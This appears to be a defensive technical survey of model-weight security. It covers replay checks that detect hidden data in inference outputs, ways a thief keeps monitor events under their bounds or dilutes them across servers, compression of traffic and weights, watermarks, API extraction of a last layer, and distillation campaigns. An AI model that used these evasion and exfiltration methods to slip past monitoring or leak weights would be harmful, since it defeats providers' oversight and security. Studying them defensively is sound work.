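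The results are also a reason to keep the seed away from the inference server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest revealing the randomness one token at a time, and also suggest choosing the tokens on a separate, isolated machine.

### The disagreement with the one-token alarm

The simplest alarm goes off at the first token labelled dangerous. In the same experiment, it flagged nearly every honest sequence and missed every thief without the seed. Honest servers set it off because the random draw sometimes picks a low-ranked token, which is labelled dangerous if the replay disagrees at that position.

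The percentages make the rule look worse than it is. On Llama-3.2-3B, 98.4% of honest sequences contained a dangerous token, but that figure requires only about four of the 250 honest answers to contain one. The rule fails because it allows no false alarms over 250 answers. Comparing the number of dangerous tokens with the number expected from honest traffic would fix this, but it would still miss the thief without the seed, whose tokens all rank near the top.

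Counting suspicious tokens would probably catch this thief. On Qwen3-30B-A3B he hid 0.12 bits per token, above the ceiling of about 0.08 implied by Rinberg and colleagues' tests on that model. That ceiling assumes that fewer than 0.5% of tokens are suspicious, so he could exceed it only by producing more suspicious tokens than honest traffic does. The thieves who knew the seed all hid less than 0.05 bits per token.

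The two papers are therefore compatible. The second supplies the counting method that the first left open, although it counts its own events instead of the labels. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both.

### From hidden bits to days

A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day produces about 222 billion tokens, at 4.5 bytes per token. At 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide about 0.84 gigabytes a day in that text. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 1,200 days if every answer carried hidden data and the thief's accounts collected all of them.

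The next table shows the same calculation for each model, using the highest rate that the monitor missed in at least 90% of sequences. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the weights sixteenfold, a case Brown and colleagues considered.

| Model | Bits per token | Days to steal one terabyte | Days after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 780 | 48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 1,200 | 74 |
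| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 3,500 | 220 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 5,200 | 330 |

These times shrink as traffic grows. At three terabytes of text a day, the higher estimate for Gemini 4 Neon, the 74 days would fall to 25. A thief who collects only some of the answers needs proportionally longer.

The experiment covers only a tiny part of such a theft. The thief hid about 265 bytes in 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Whether the monitor would catch him over the remaining billions of answers depends on whether his altered answers trigger any of the seven events more often than the bound allows.

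### An excess that never adds up

If a thief keeps every event below its bound, the monitor soon stops betting and evidence never builds up, however long the theft lasts. With only 125 calibration answers, the bounds are loose. Suppose a thief without the seed alters one answer in 20. Even if every altered answer triggers an event that honest answers never trigger, the event's rate is 5%, just under its bound of 5.6%. He would leak an average of 0.005 to 0.009 bits per token and need 11 to 19 years to steal a terabyte. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues did not test this strategy.

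More calibration data would easily narrow the gap. If the honest rate is 8%, the bound would fall from about 19% with 125 answers to about 8.8% with 12,500. An event that never occurred in 12,500 answers would have a bound of 0.06%.

If a provider knew the honest rate exactly, any steady excess would eventually show, so the thief would have to hide less and less data in each answer. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) describes the resulting square root law. In many models of hidden communication, four times as much traffic allows only twice as much hidden data, while in others hidden data can grow in proportion to traffic. The thief can get this proportional growth when the monitor's bounds leave room above the honest rate.

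A thief who controls only one server in 10,000 can also dilute his changes, because they would appear in at most one in 10,000 of the answers combined by a service-wide monitor. The provider therefore needs a monitor for each server, but 10,000 monitors with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each could produce 50 false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold from 200 to two million would bring the chance of any false alarm back to 0.5%. Because the scores multiply from one answer to the next, detection would take only about 2.7 times as long.

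### Servers that turn bad later

In the experiments, the thief was active from the first answer, but in practice a server may run honestly for months before someone takes it over. The published betting rule responds slowly to such a change because r is an average over all answers since monitoring began.

Suppose an event has an honest rate of 8% and a bound of 19%, and a break-in raises its rate to 75%. The monitor does not start betting on the event until its average rate passes 19%, which takes about a fifth as long as the server had been honest. After 100 honest days, the thief would have nearly 20 days before the first bet.

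Restarting the monitor every day would fix this, but each restart would add a new chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the limit would be about two false alarms per monitor. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues cite work by Shin and colleagues, who combine many restarted monitors to detect changes, but they do not use that method.

### When traffic changes

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay as they were during calibration. A new product or a software update could raise the honest mismatch rate above the bounds and set off the alarm. The server must also be honest during calibration, because otherwise mismatches caused by theft would be counted as normal.

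The tests probably had less numerical noise than a real service would, because the servers handled one request at a time, which avoids rounding differences from changing batch sizes. Real answers can also be much longer than 512 tokens. Longer answers are more likely to trigger every event even on an honest server, which leaves the monitor nothing unusual to detect.

Thieves can choose their own prompts too. A provider could calibrate separately for different kinds of traffic, and a companion paper by the same three researchers takes a step toward this. It adjusts the check so that predictable and unpredictable text produce the same rate of false alarms per token, and adds a test for a single answer. That test limits false alarms only for a single check, so it does not replace the running score. The researchers are due to present the paper at an IEEE workshop in Sendai, Japan, held from 7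 to 11 December 2026.

### Small secrets

Even a quick alarm can come too late to protect an encryption key. The monitor updates its score only after an answer is complete, by which time a streaming service has already sent it. On Llama-3.2-3B, the thief without the seed could send about 130 bits in the 6 answers before the median alarm, about half of a 256-bit key. On the other three models he could send about 470 to 740 bits before the median alarm, enough for at least one whole key. The thief who knew the seed on Qwen3-30B-A3B would need about 30 answers to send a key, without setting off an alarm.

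## Experiments that shrink the traffic or shrink the weights

A monitor that needs several answers before it raises an alarm helps only if the thief cannot finish stealing the weights first. The outbound limit delays the thief, and the length of the delay depends on the ratio between the size of the weights and the amount of text customers need each day. The provider can lengthen the delay by compressing its answers and lowering the limit to match, while the thief can shorten it by compressing the weights.

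### Sending text in fewer bits

Ordinary compression programs such as gzip look for repeated strings. A language model can compress text further because it predicts what comes next, and a method called arithmetic coding turns good predictions into short messages.

Suppose the sender wants to transmit "fine and warm", and both sides run the same model. For the first word, the model gives "nice" a probability of 0.6, "fine" 0.3 and "mild" 0.1. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 in those proportions and keeps the part for "fine". It then divides that part according to the probabilities of the next word, and so on.

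| Word | Probability | Part of the line that remains |
|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| and | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.84 |
| warm | 0.5 | 0.72 to 0.84 |

Any number in the last range identifies all three words. Binary fractions that begin with 1100 run from 0.75 to 0.8125, so those four bits are enough. The phrase takes 104 bits as plain text. The receiver sees that the number falls in the part for "fine", writes that word, gets the next probabilities from its own copy of the model, and continues.

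Encoding a word with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an expected word takes almost none and a one-in-a-thousand word takes about ten. The three words take 3.06 bits in total. The sender rounds up to whole bits only once per message, which adds little to a long answer. If one model writes the text and another is used to code it, the message grows by the relative entropy between the two, which Cachin used to measure how detectable a hidden message is.

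### A weaker model on both sides

The strong model would compress its own answers best, but the receiver would then need a copy of the weights that the limit is meant to protect. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research proposes compressing them with a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The strong model runs only in the inner data centre, where it writes the answer and a copy of the weaker model compresses it. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to restore the text, then passes it on.

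The company can compress the strong model's answers into fewer bits by training the weaker model to imitate it and rewarding the strong model for short, predictable answers. In an early test by Fabien Roger, a small model fine-tuned to imitate a larger one compressed the larger model's answers to less than one bit per token. The larger model always picked its most likely token, which makes text easier to compress. Greenblatt thought that reaching the 0.1 bits per token he hoped for would take further measures.

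### How far chat text shrinks

Roy Rinberg and Keri Warr, who also worked on the replay check, tested the idea on a larger scale with other researchers in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026). They sorted the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the dataset used in the replay tests, by topic. For each of ten topics, they trained an adapter, a small add-on that specialises a model, for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B.

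Gzip compressed the conversations to 0.77 of their original size, the general model to 0.18, and the adapter for the right topic to 0.09. A real service would have to choose the adapter from the prompt alone, before the answer exists. The software picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10 because even the wrong adapters had learned how chatbots write.

These ratios are relative to 15 bits per token, enough to number every token in Mistral's vocabulary. Plain text takes up more space, so the saving relative to plain text is larger. At a ratio of 0.10, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would need to send only about 40 gigabytes. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because a small vocabulary splits text into more tokens.

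The gain depends on the kind of text. For code, the ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.10, but adapters trained on Wikipedia articles lowered it only from 0.176 to 0.148. The paper states that chatbot text is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia, but it compares chat text compressed with adapters to Wikipedia text compressed without them. Without adapters, the two ratios are almost the same.

Answers can shrink further if their wording is allowed to change. Rinberg and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solve competition maths problems and then rewrite each solution as briefly as possible. Compressed rewrites took up 0.039 of the original size, compared with 0.073 for ordinary solutions. The rewrites were about four times shorter, but the compressed size only halved because text without stock phrases is harder to predict. Keeping the most compressible of ten rewrites lowered the ratio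 to 0.034, rounded to 0.03 in the paper's summary, without noticeably reducing accuracy. The researchers did not check whether people found the short versions as clear, and customers who want an explanation may not.

### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme scheme sends only ten bits per answer out of the secure site. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, attempts a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its work. If Haiku runs identically inside and outside the site, the inside copy can generate the same questions, so only Opus's ten answers have to leave. A company could then set a very tight limit on data leaving the site that holds its best model, and let a weaker model write everything customers see.

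Rinberg and colleagues tried this on problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved. The table gives the percentage that Haiku then got right. As a control, Haiku also answered its own questions.

| Test | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 27.6 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
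| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4 | 37.9 | 51.5 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 206 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 13.1 |

In the paper, ten bits close 23% to 72% of the gap on the five easier tests and 7% to 38% on the three harder ones, though the 72% comes from only 12 problems. More importantly, Haiku did nearly as well with no help from Opus, whose answers added about two percentage points averaged over the eight tests. The gains on programs and expert questions were large only when Opus also wrote the questions, and in a real service those questions would also have to be sent out of the building.

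Opus could also see the correct answer in these runs. In a more realistic version, Opus wrote its own solution first, and an AI judge could end the questioning early. Haiku's success rate fell on all eight tests, from an average of 26.6% to 22.0%, counting problems that Opus could not solve either. Haiku reached 21.9% when it answered its own questions. So far, the ten bits carry very little of the stronger model's ability.

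### What a provider could use now

Arithmetic coding with a shared model is the closest to practical use, but both machines must compute the same probabilities. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) explains that even a small difference can make the receiver decode a wrong token, which changes the context for every later token and ruins the rest of the message. It proposes a code in which the two sides use their differing predictions to agree on a third set of probabilities. This works only if the differences are small.

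The other solution is to remove the differences. In *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPU routines that add numbers in a fixed order, like those developed for reproducible answers. The receiver recovered every test file exactly when it and the sender ran as separate processes on the same type of GPU. With a model of only half a billion parameters, Wikipedia text shrank to about 11% of its original size and code to 7%. The Wikipedia output from xz, a strong conventional compression program, was 2.7 times as large.

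It was also far slower, with one Nvidia H100 GPU decompressing 43 kilobytes of text a second, against 107 megabytes for xz. At that speed, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day would need about 270 GPUs to decompress it and 140 to compress it, plus spare capacity for busy hours. A company with that much traffic could probably afford this. The GPU handled 256 pieces of text at once, so each came out at nearly 40 tokens a second, which is faster than people read.

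Compression would also remove the garbled answers that expose a thief who replaces all the traffic with stolen data. The receiver decompresses any random-looking string of bits into fluent text, because the bits play the same role as the random draws that normally pick the words. Customers would get plausible answers of the weaker model's quality, so staff might take much longer to notice. A replay check would catch this quickly, since the strong model would not have written those words.

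Compressing the traffic does little to stop a thief who hides data in the choice between words the model rates almost equally likely. The client receives the same words however few bits the provider uses to send them, so the hidden data arrives intact.

### How far weights shrink

A provider's compressed model still has to run quickly, but a thief can compress a model much further and repair it afterwards with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two open Qwen2 models. They measured the models' ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

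| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction | MMLU score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | None | 56.5 | |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 1.0 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 1.6 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 8.1 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | None | 70.5 | |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 5.0 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 9.3 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 22.0 |

The paper's main claim is 16-fold compression for a loss of 1.6 points on MMLU, but that loss is from the row at 1.15 bits, where the compression is really 14-fold. MMLU also makes the damage look small, because on ordinary web text the same compressed model's perplexity was about 50% higher than the original's.

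The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits it scored 14.5 points above a standard compression method but 22 points below the original. Part of the reason may be that its repair training used 50 million tokens, while the smaller model's used a billion. A thief could manage the longer training, since a billion tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the original. Random weights given the same repair training still scored at chance, so the knowledge came from the stolen weights, not the repair.

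For large models, Brown and colleagues suggest 100-fold compression or more, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed little error even at 0.1 bits per parameter. But they measured error as the average squared difference between the original and restored weights, and did not test whether the restored model could answer questions.

A low error of this kind can mislead, because if the weights are all tiny numbers, replacing every one with zero also gives a tiny error. According to information theory, if weights are independent and follow a bell curve, storing 0.1 bits per weight removes at most 13% of the error that zeros would leave. Real weights have some structure, so a good method can do better, but the 100-fold claim needs a test of the compressed model's abilities.

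Other researchers have tested models at less extreme compression, with methods that keep the model usable in compressed form. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 64.48 on seven tests at 0.8 bits per parameter, a 20-fold reduction, against 64.40 for the original. *PocketLLM* (2025) reports that simple fine-tuning restored accuracy after 20-fold compression. *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025) reports a perplexity of 3.36 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 2 bits, an 8-fold reduction. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better, and two rival methods scored 3.78 and 3.91. *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) still describes 2 bits or fewer as much harder than 3 or 4. A defender should therefore plan for a 10- to 20-fold reduction and treat 100-fold as an open possibility.

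These reductions are measured from 16 bits per parameter. If a provider already stores its model at 4 bits, shrinking it to one bit only cuts the time needed for the theft to a quarter. The next table combines both kinds of compression for a one-terabyte model and a service that sends out a terabyte of plain text a day. It assumes that the limit equals the average traffic, and that the thief fills all of it with stolen data and collects all of that data. The yes-or-no row assumes 500-token answers.

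| How answers leave | Gigabytes a day | Full weights | 4-fold smaller | 16-fold smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1,000 | 1 day | 6 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Half-billion-parameter model (Yan and colleagues) | 110 | 9 days | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 13 days | 3.3 days | 20 hours |
| Mistral-7B with adapters | 40 | 25 days | 6 days | 1.6 days |
| Brief rewrites | 14 | 71 days | 18 days | 4.5 days |
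| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.56 | 1,800 days | 450 days | 110 days |

If the provider compresses its traffic with Mistral-7B and the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the thief needs 20 hours to extract them, about the same as if neither side had compressed anything. The provider gains most if it already serves a heavily compressed model, because the thief can then shrink the weights by less. The thief must also compress the weights on the servers he has taken over, and Brown and colleagues note that the provider might notice the extra computation.

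### Weights that resist compression

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that change the weights. In one, they made a 1.5-billion-parameter model harder to compress by training it further on 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between rows of weights. Less correlated weights look more random and have fewer patterns for a compressor to exploit. This made compression only 3% to 10% less effective, so a 100-day theft would take at most about 110 days.

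### Rearranging the weights

Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague, described a more ambitious idea in a December 2023 document, *Gauge transformations for securing model inference*. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same answers, so a server can switch between them to make pieces stolen at different times incompatible. For example, if part of a model multiplies its input by 3 and then by 4, multiplying by 6 and then by 2 gives the same result. If the server switches from the first pair to the second overnight, a thief who copied the 3 on Monday and the 2 on Tuesday ends up with a model that multiplies by 6 instead of 12.

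In a real model, the server can shuffle the neurons (small computing units) as long as it reorders their connections to match. Greenblatt notes that this is very fast. If the server did this repeatedly, a thief who took the weights in small pieces over months would get pieces that don't fit together. To avoid this, the thief would have to convert each new version back to a standard order without attracting attention, or send out much more data.

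Brown and colleagues tested a version that transforms the weights in the layers that relate tokens to one another, and found that it fails when used alone. Some quantities stay the same under every rearrangement, just as 12 does in the example, and a thief can use them to line the pieces up. The researchers lined up one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way and put it into a smaller model, where a few dozen training steps made it work. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so the defence may still hinder a thief.

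Adding noise to the weights increased the error in lining them up by nearly 50%, but it lowered the MMLU score by 6%. The researchers expected a skilled thief to filter out such simple noise. They suggest looking for rearrangements that nobody can efficiently undo.

### Forensic watermarks

A forensic watermark can show where a stolen copy of a model came from, though it does not slow the theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a model by making tiny changes to selected weights. The label can record when and on which server the provider made that copy. If the model turns up elsewhere, the owner can read the label, investigate that server and use the result in court. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, so a provider could give every server its own.

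The label survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of its raw bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole label. The researchers consider watermarking the most attractive of their three defences because it adds little overhead and is robust.

The watermark test was much gentler than the theft they describe. Their thief compresses the weights to about one bit each and then trains the model on a billion tokens, roughly 800 times as many as in that test. Compression could erase the tiny changes that encode the label. They did not test the watermark against compression or a thief who deliberately tries to remove it.

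## Attacks on live services by clients acting alone

A customer with only an account can learn a little about a model's weights. In 2024 two teams did this on OpenAI's commercial services, but they learned only about the model's last layer. Rival companies have since used accounts on a far larger scale to copy how a model behaves, which doesn't require its weights.

### Recovering the last layer

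Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the embedding projection layer, the last step of the calculation. The rest of the model reduces the text so far to a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. Multiplying the two gives each token a score, which the software then turns into a probability:

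scores = W × (list of h numbers)

A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h is often only a few thousand, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Suppose h is 2, the two numbers are a and b, and the vocabulary has three words. The model scores "nice" as a + b, "fine" as a − b and "mild" as 2a. Whatever the prompt, the score for "mild" is the sum of the other two, so the three scores, plotted as a point in three-dimensional space, always lie on the same plane.

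A client who sees enough complete sets of scores can find h by counting how many are independent. The same data show the plane in which the scores lie, which determines W up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix. The client cannot identify that matrix because many sets of weights give the same answers, and Shlegeris wanted to use this freedom as a defence.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models.

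| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. According to the paper's summary, recovering the layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000, but this figure applies only to the cheaper of the two versions.

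The method stops at the last layer because only that layer is a plain multiplication, which algebra can largely undo. The earlier layers also include nonlinear operations, which multiplication alone cannot reproduce, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them. Other methods can recover whole networks, but only small ones of a simple type, and only if the attacker can change the inputs by tiny amounts. Attackers can't do this with a language model because it accepts only whole tokens.

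The last layer is also a small part of a large model. With a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it contains about 410 million weights, which would be 6% of a 7-billion-parameter model. In a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, a layer four times as wide would still make up less than 0.1% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in losing the layer, although its width hints at a model's total size. They found it worrying, however, that a customer could recover any exact weights of a commercial model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI services published in November, still uses their result as an example of exact extraction.

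### What providers changed

The attack relied on an interface feature that returned the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token, and on another, called logit bias, that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too. After the researchers warned OpenAI and Google, both companies changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

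Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently had the same idea in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo from nearly 6,000 sets of scores for under $1,000. The data suggested a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted data can only raise the count. OpenAI asked for the exact figure to be kept secret, so outsiders can't check the guess against it.

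Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a flaw to fix, but Finlayson and colleagues thought providers could leave it open because the scores identify the model. Customers could use them to detect that a provider had quietly updated its model or replaced it with another.

They also doubted that hiding the probabilities would be enough. They estimated that mapping the space of possible scores for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $400 to $2,700 with probabilities and $16,000 without them, which a rival company could easily afford. Removing logit bias would work, since they knew of no way to recover full scores without it, but customers use it for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words.

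The two features did not disappear entirely. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still offered both logit bias and the probability of the top token. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) uses probabilities of the most likely tokens, collected from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from OpenAI models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6.

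Newer papers show that a short list of probabilities can leak a model's behaviour and inputs, but none of these leaks gives a client more of the weights. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that a client who receives true probabilities for the most likely next tokens is uncertain only about how the remaining probability is divided. If the top five add up to 99%, the client is missing only the split of the last 1%. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 scores also reveal details of the input that the question did not ask about. *Better Language Model Inversion* uses probabilities to recover hidden prompts.

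### Copying behaviour through accounts

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, produces new weights that behave somewhat like the originals. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of similar conduct in a memo to Congress that month, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Lawfare cites a Google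 report of a 100,000-query attack on Gemini.

Anthropic's later figures were much larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic told two US senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models in about six weeks. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered cases up to August. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), it named seven labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Infobae adds that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added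 together.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusations with an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

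The next day, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The ministry also said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*.

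### How much distillation explains

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. They say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. Anthropic says only that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, while China's foreign ministry credits the country's own strength in science, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

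Part of the advisory's case against DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The original R1 came out in January 2025, so these two models could have contributed only to later updates.

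The amount of data suggests distillation matters most in the final stages of training. If the average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 150 billion tokens, or 1.5% of a 10-trillion-token training set. That is far too little to replace the general text a model learns from first, but plenty for teaching a trained model to reason, write code or use tools. The advisory mostly lists skills of this kind. A company still needs the chips and expertise to train the underlying model, and Anthropic notes that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips.

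*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows how much a weak model can gain from worked solutions. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on either final answers or the written reasoning of three commercial models, then tested it on maths problems.

| Training material | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
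| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Reasoning greatly improved scores on the easier problems but added only one to five points on the harder ones. The starting scores were so low that some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. The copy still fell far short of a leading model. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also said in April that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

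### Honest answers pass every check

A replay check does not detect either kind of attack. The server has not been compromised, so the model's output is correct and the tokens match.

Limiting outbound traffic does not help either. At 1,000 tokens per exchange and 4.5 bytes per token, all the text that Alibaba's operators collected in three months would total about 680 gigabytes. That is about 7 gigabytes a day, or 0.7% of the traffic of a service that sends out a terabyte a day. A last layer of 410 million weights takes up 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A cap low enough to block either transfer would also shut out paying customers.

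### Checks on accounts

The provider has to look for suspicious customers instead. The simplest measure is to limit each account's use, but the known campaigns varied greatly in how heavily they used each account. The table shows the average number of reported exchanges per account per day.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests (Infobae) | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
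| Alibaba, April to June (eWeek) | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.AI (Infobae) | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, busiest day (Infobae) | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |

A limit of 100 a day would have hampered the last two campaigns but not the first two, whose accounts looked no busier than an ordinary customer's. A distiller who reaches a limit can also open more accounts. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

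Stricter identity checks make each new account more expensive. Anthropic tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had exploited those routes most often. By September it was also banning accounts of resellers and users in unsupported regions if they failed verification, according to Ankura (2026), a consulting firm.

Looking at many requests together reveals more than judging each one alone. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query in an extraction attack may look plausible while the evidence builds up over a window of traffic. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing, and traced some to individual researchers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that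 the US agencies recommend watching for accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use. But a legitimate business that leaves AI agents working overnight can look much the same.

These measures have not stopped distillation. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in February and nearly 200 million in September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic accusa Alibaba e DeepSeek*. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation goes undetected.

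### Giving away less in each answer

A provider can also make its answers less useful for training by keeping the model's reasoning inside the data centre. Greenblatt recommended this to reduce traffic, but it also denies distillers the material that helped most on GSM8K. Many services send a summary of the reasoning instead. *The Distillation Game* found that a smaller model learns less from summaries than from full reasoning but still improves noticeably. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from several commercial models, so hiding it is not completely reliable. Ankura reports that Anthropic has since begun encrypting its models' reasoning and restricting what new API accounts can change in a conversation.

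Providers can defend against parameter extraction by withholding probabilities or adding noise to them, and by restricting logit bias. Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding customers from using logit bias and probabilities in the same request, which would make their attack about ten times as expensive.

The US agencies go further and recommend that providers secretly alter answers to suspected distillers or route them to weaker models. A customer flagged by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing why. The provider would also have to record every such change in the log used for replay checks, or the checks would wrongly flag uncompromised servers.

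## Measurements of leaks through timing, packet sizes and metadata

A trusted machine can recompute the text a server should have sent, but not when the server should have sent it, because the timing depends on how busy the chips were. An attacker who controls the inference server can therefore send every answer unaltered and still pass information to an accomplice by varying the pauses between packets, the number of tokens in each packet, or the metadata sent with the answer.

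### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Even with access to files and messages blocked, the program could encode data in the bill, since its owner has to receive a copy. It could also switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same computer could detect the changes in speed. Lampson called paths like the second one covert channels. He added that a clever code can get a message through however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

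Lampson's remedy was to let the customer decide what goes into each channel. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system would slow the program down or add pointless disk activity to match a pattern set in advance. He warned that this could be expensive and that a customer willing to accept some leakage could cap the channel's speed instead. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

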